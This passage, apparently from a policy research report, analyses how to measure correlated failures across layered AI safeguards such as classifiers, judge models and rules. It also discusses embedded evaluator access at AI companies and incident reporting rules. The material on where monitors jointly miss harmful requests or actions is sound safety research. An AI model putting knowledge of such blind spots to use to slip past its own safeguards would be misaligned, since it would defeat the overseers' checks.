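Suppose an input classifier blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests. An output classifier checks the answers to the other 100 and misses 60. The joint miss rate is 6%, but the log does not record what the output classifier would have done with the 900 blocked requests, so it is consistent with both dependent and independent failures. If the output classifier would have missed 40 of the 900, its overall miss rate would be 10% and β would be about 0.58. If it would have missed 540, its overall miss rate would be 60%, and 60 joint misses would be exactly the number expected from independent failures.

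Developers could resolve this by sending a random sample of blocked requests through the remaining layers without delivering the answers. For an agent's actions, the later checks would have to run in an isolated copy of the system. This uses computing time and creates harmful material that the developer must store securely. Keeping users' conversations also raises privacy questions.

Even a log of every verdict does not identify the joint misses, because neither safeguard flags them. Developers need blind samples of unflagged traffic to find them. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, but applying this method to two safeguards assumes that they are independent, which is what the study is trying to find out. If both safeguards catch the same 860 requests and each catches another 40 alone, the method estimates 40 × 40 / 860, or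 about two joint misses, whereas the first case above has 60.

Near misses, the demands that all but one layer missed, are easier to find than demands that every layer missed. All four of Yang's judges missed the same 19 dangerous actions, and the rules caught 17 of them. A log of what the rules alone caught would have revealed those 17, but not the two that every layer missed. In general, near misses are limited to what the last layer can detect.

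### How long the weights would last

SINTEF could use several years of records because valves change slowly. AI developers replace models within months, so a long study might produce weights for stacks that nobody runs any more. Weights for types of safeguard may stay valid longer, since the gap between pairs of judges and pairs that included the rules remained when Yang changed model versions.

The weights could still become outdated as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, so the β for two judges may rise. A checklist calibrated on older judges would then underestimate β and overstate the protection that a second judge adds.

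Developers could test for this after each model change. If the checklist predicts a joint miss rate of 0.5%, they should expect ten joint misses in 2,000 fresh demands. If that prediction still held, sixteen or more would occur less than 5% of the time, so that result could trigger a new calibration. If the true rate had doubled, this test would detect it about 84% of the time. The demands would have to stay secret, because developers who patch their safeguards against known test cases lower the joint miss rate on those cases without necessarily lowering it elsewhere.

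### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers can test public models, but they cannot see most of a company's safeguards or how its staff maintain them. However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR could collect safeguard verdicts if Anthropic's teams can see them.

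Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation, which includes testing safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture helps organisations in many industries deploy AI, so it might be able to bring in some of the additional stacks that a calibration study needs. Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

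OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes work with four outside organisations to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessments begin with models in training and internal use, so they would provide little evidence about the classifiers that protect public products. The table shows the access most relevant to calibration.

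| Evaluator | Relevant access at OpenAI | Limit for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Monitoring records, checkpoints and transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviours | Flagged cases exclude joint misses |
| Transluce | Transcripts, internal alignment tests and safety-case documents | No safeguard verdicts among the listed access |

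METR's assessment comes closest to a search for joint misses, since it will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of the monitors. To calculate a joint miss rate, METR would need every layer's result for the same set of actions, including actions that no layer flagged.

Two embedded pilots at OpenAI are short for a study that should follow several model changes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments and detailed reports at least every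 quarter. That schedule would suit a checklist whose weights may stay valid for only a few months.

The checklist questions about procedures and training also require interviews. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not already approved. But Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

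Redactions could keep other researchers from checking the weights. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Transluce cannot publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models.

A calibration study could be useful without publishing much data. For a stack of five safeguards, 32 counts would show how many demands each combination of safeguards missed. Researchers could refit the weights using these counts, the checklist answers and a description of the attacker, without seeing any prompts. A company might still object to publishing the counts under its name, because they would show how weak each safeguard was.

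METR has access at both companies and could use the same definitions in each. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. Even with identical methods, two companies are too few to estimate how much staff training or safety culture affects β. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access.

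### Incident reports

Incident reports could provide the kind of evidence that maintenance notifications provided offshore, if they recorded which safeguards had failed and why. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes close to this. Developers who follow its safety chapter report serious incidents with a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They also report related patterns, such as near-miss data.

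California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less information. As enacted, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, all of which a developer can provide without naming any safeguards.

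Even detailed reports could not provide a joint miss rate, because they leave out the demands that the safeguards stopped and the misses that caused no serious harm. They would be more useful for finding shared causes that the checklist omits. If several companies reported that a classifier and a judge had failed because they used the same truncated input, the checklist's developers could add a question about truncated inputs and test its weight in the next calibration.
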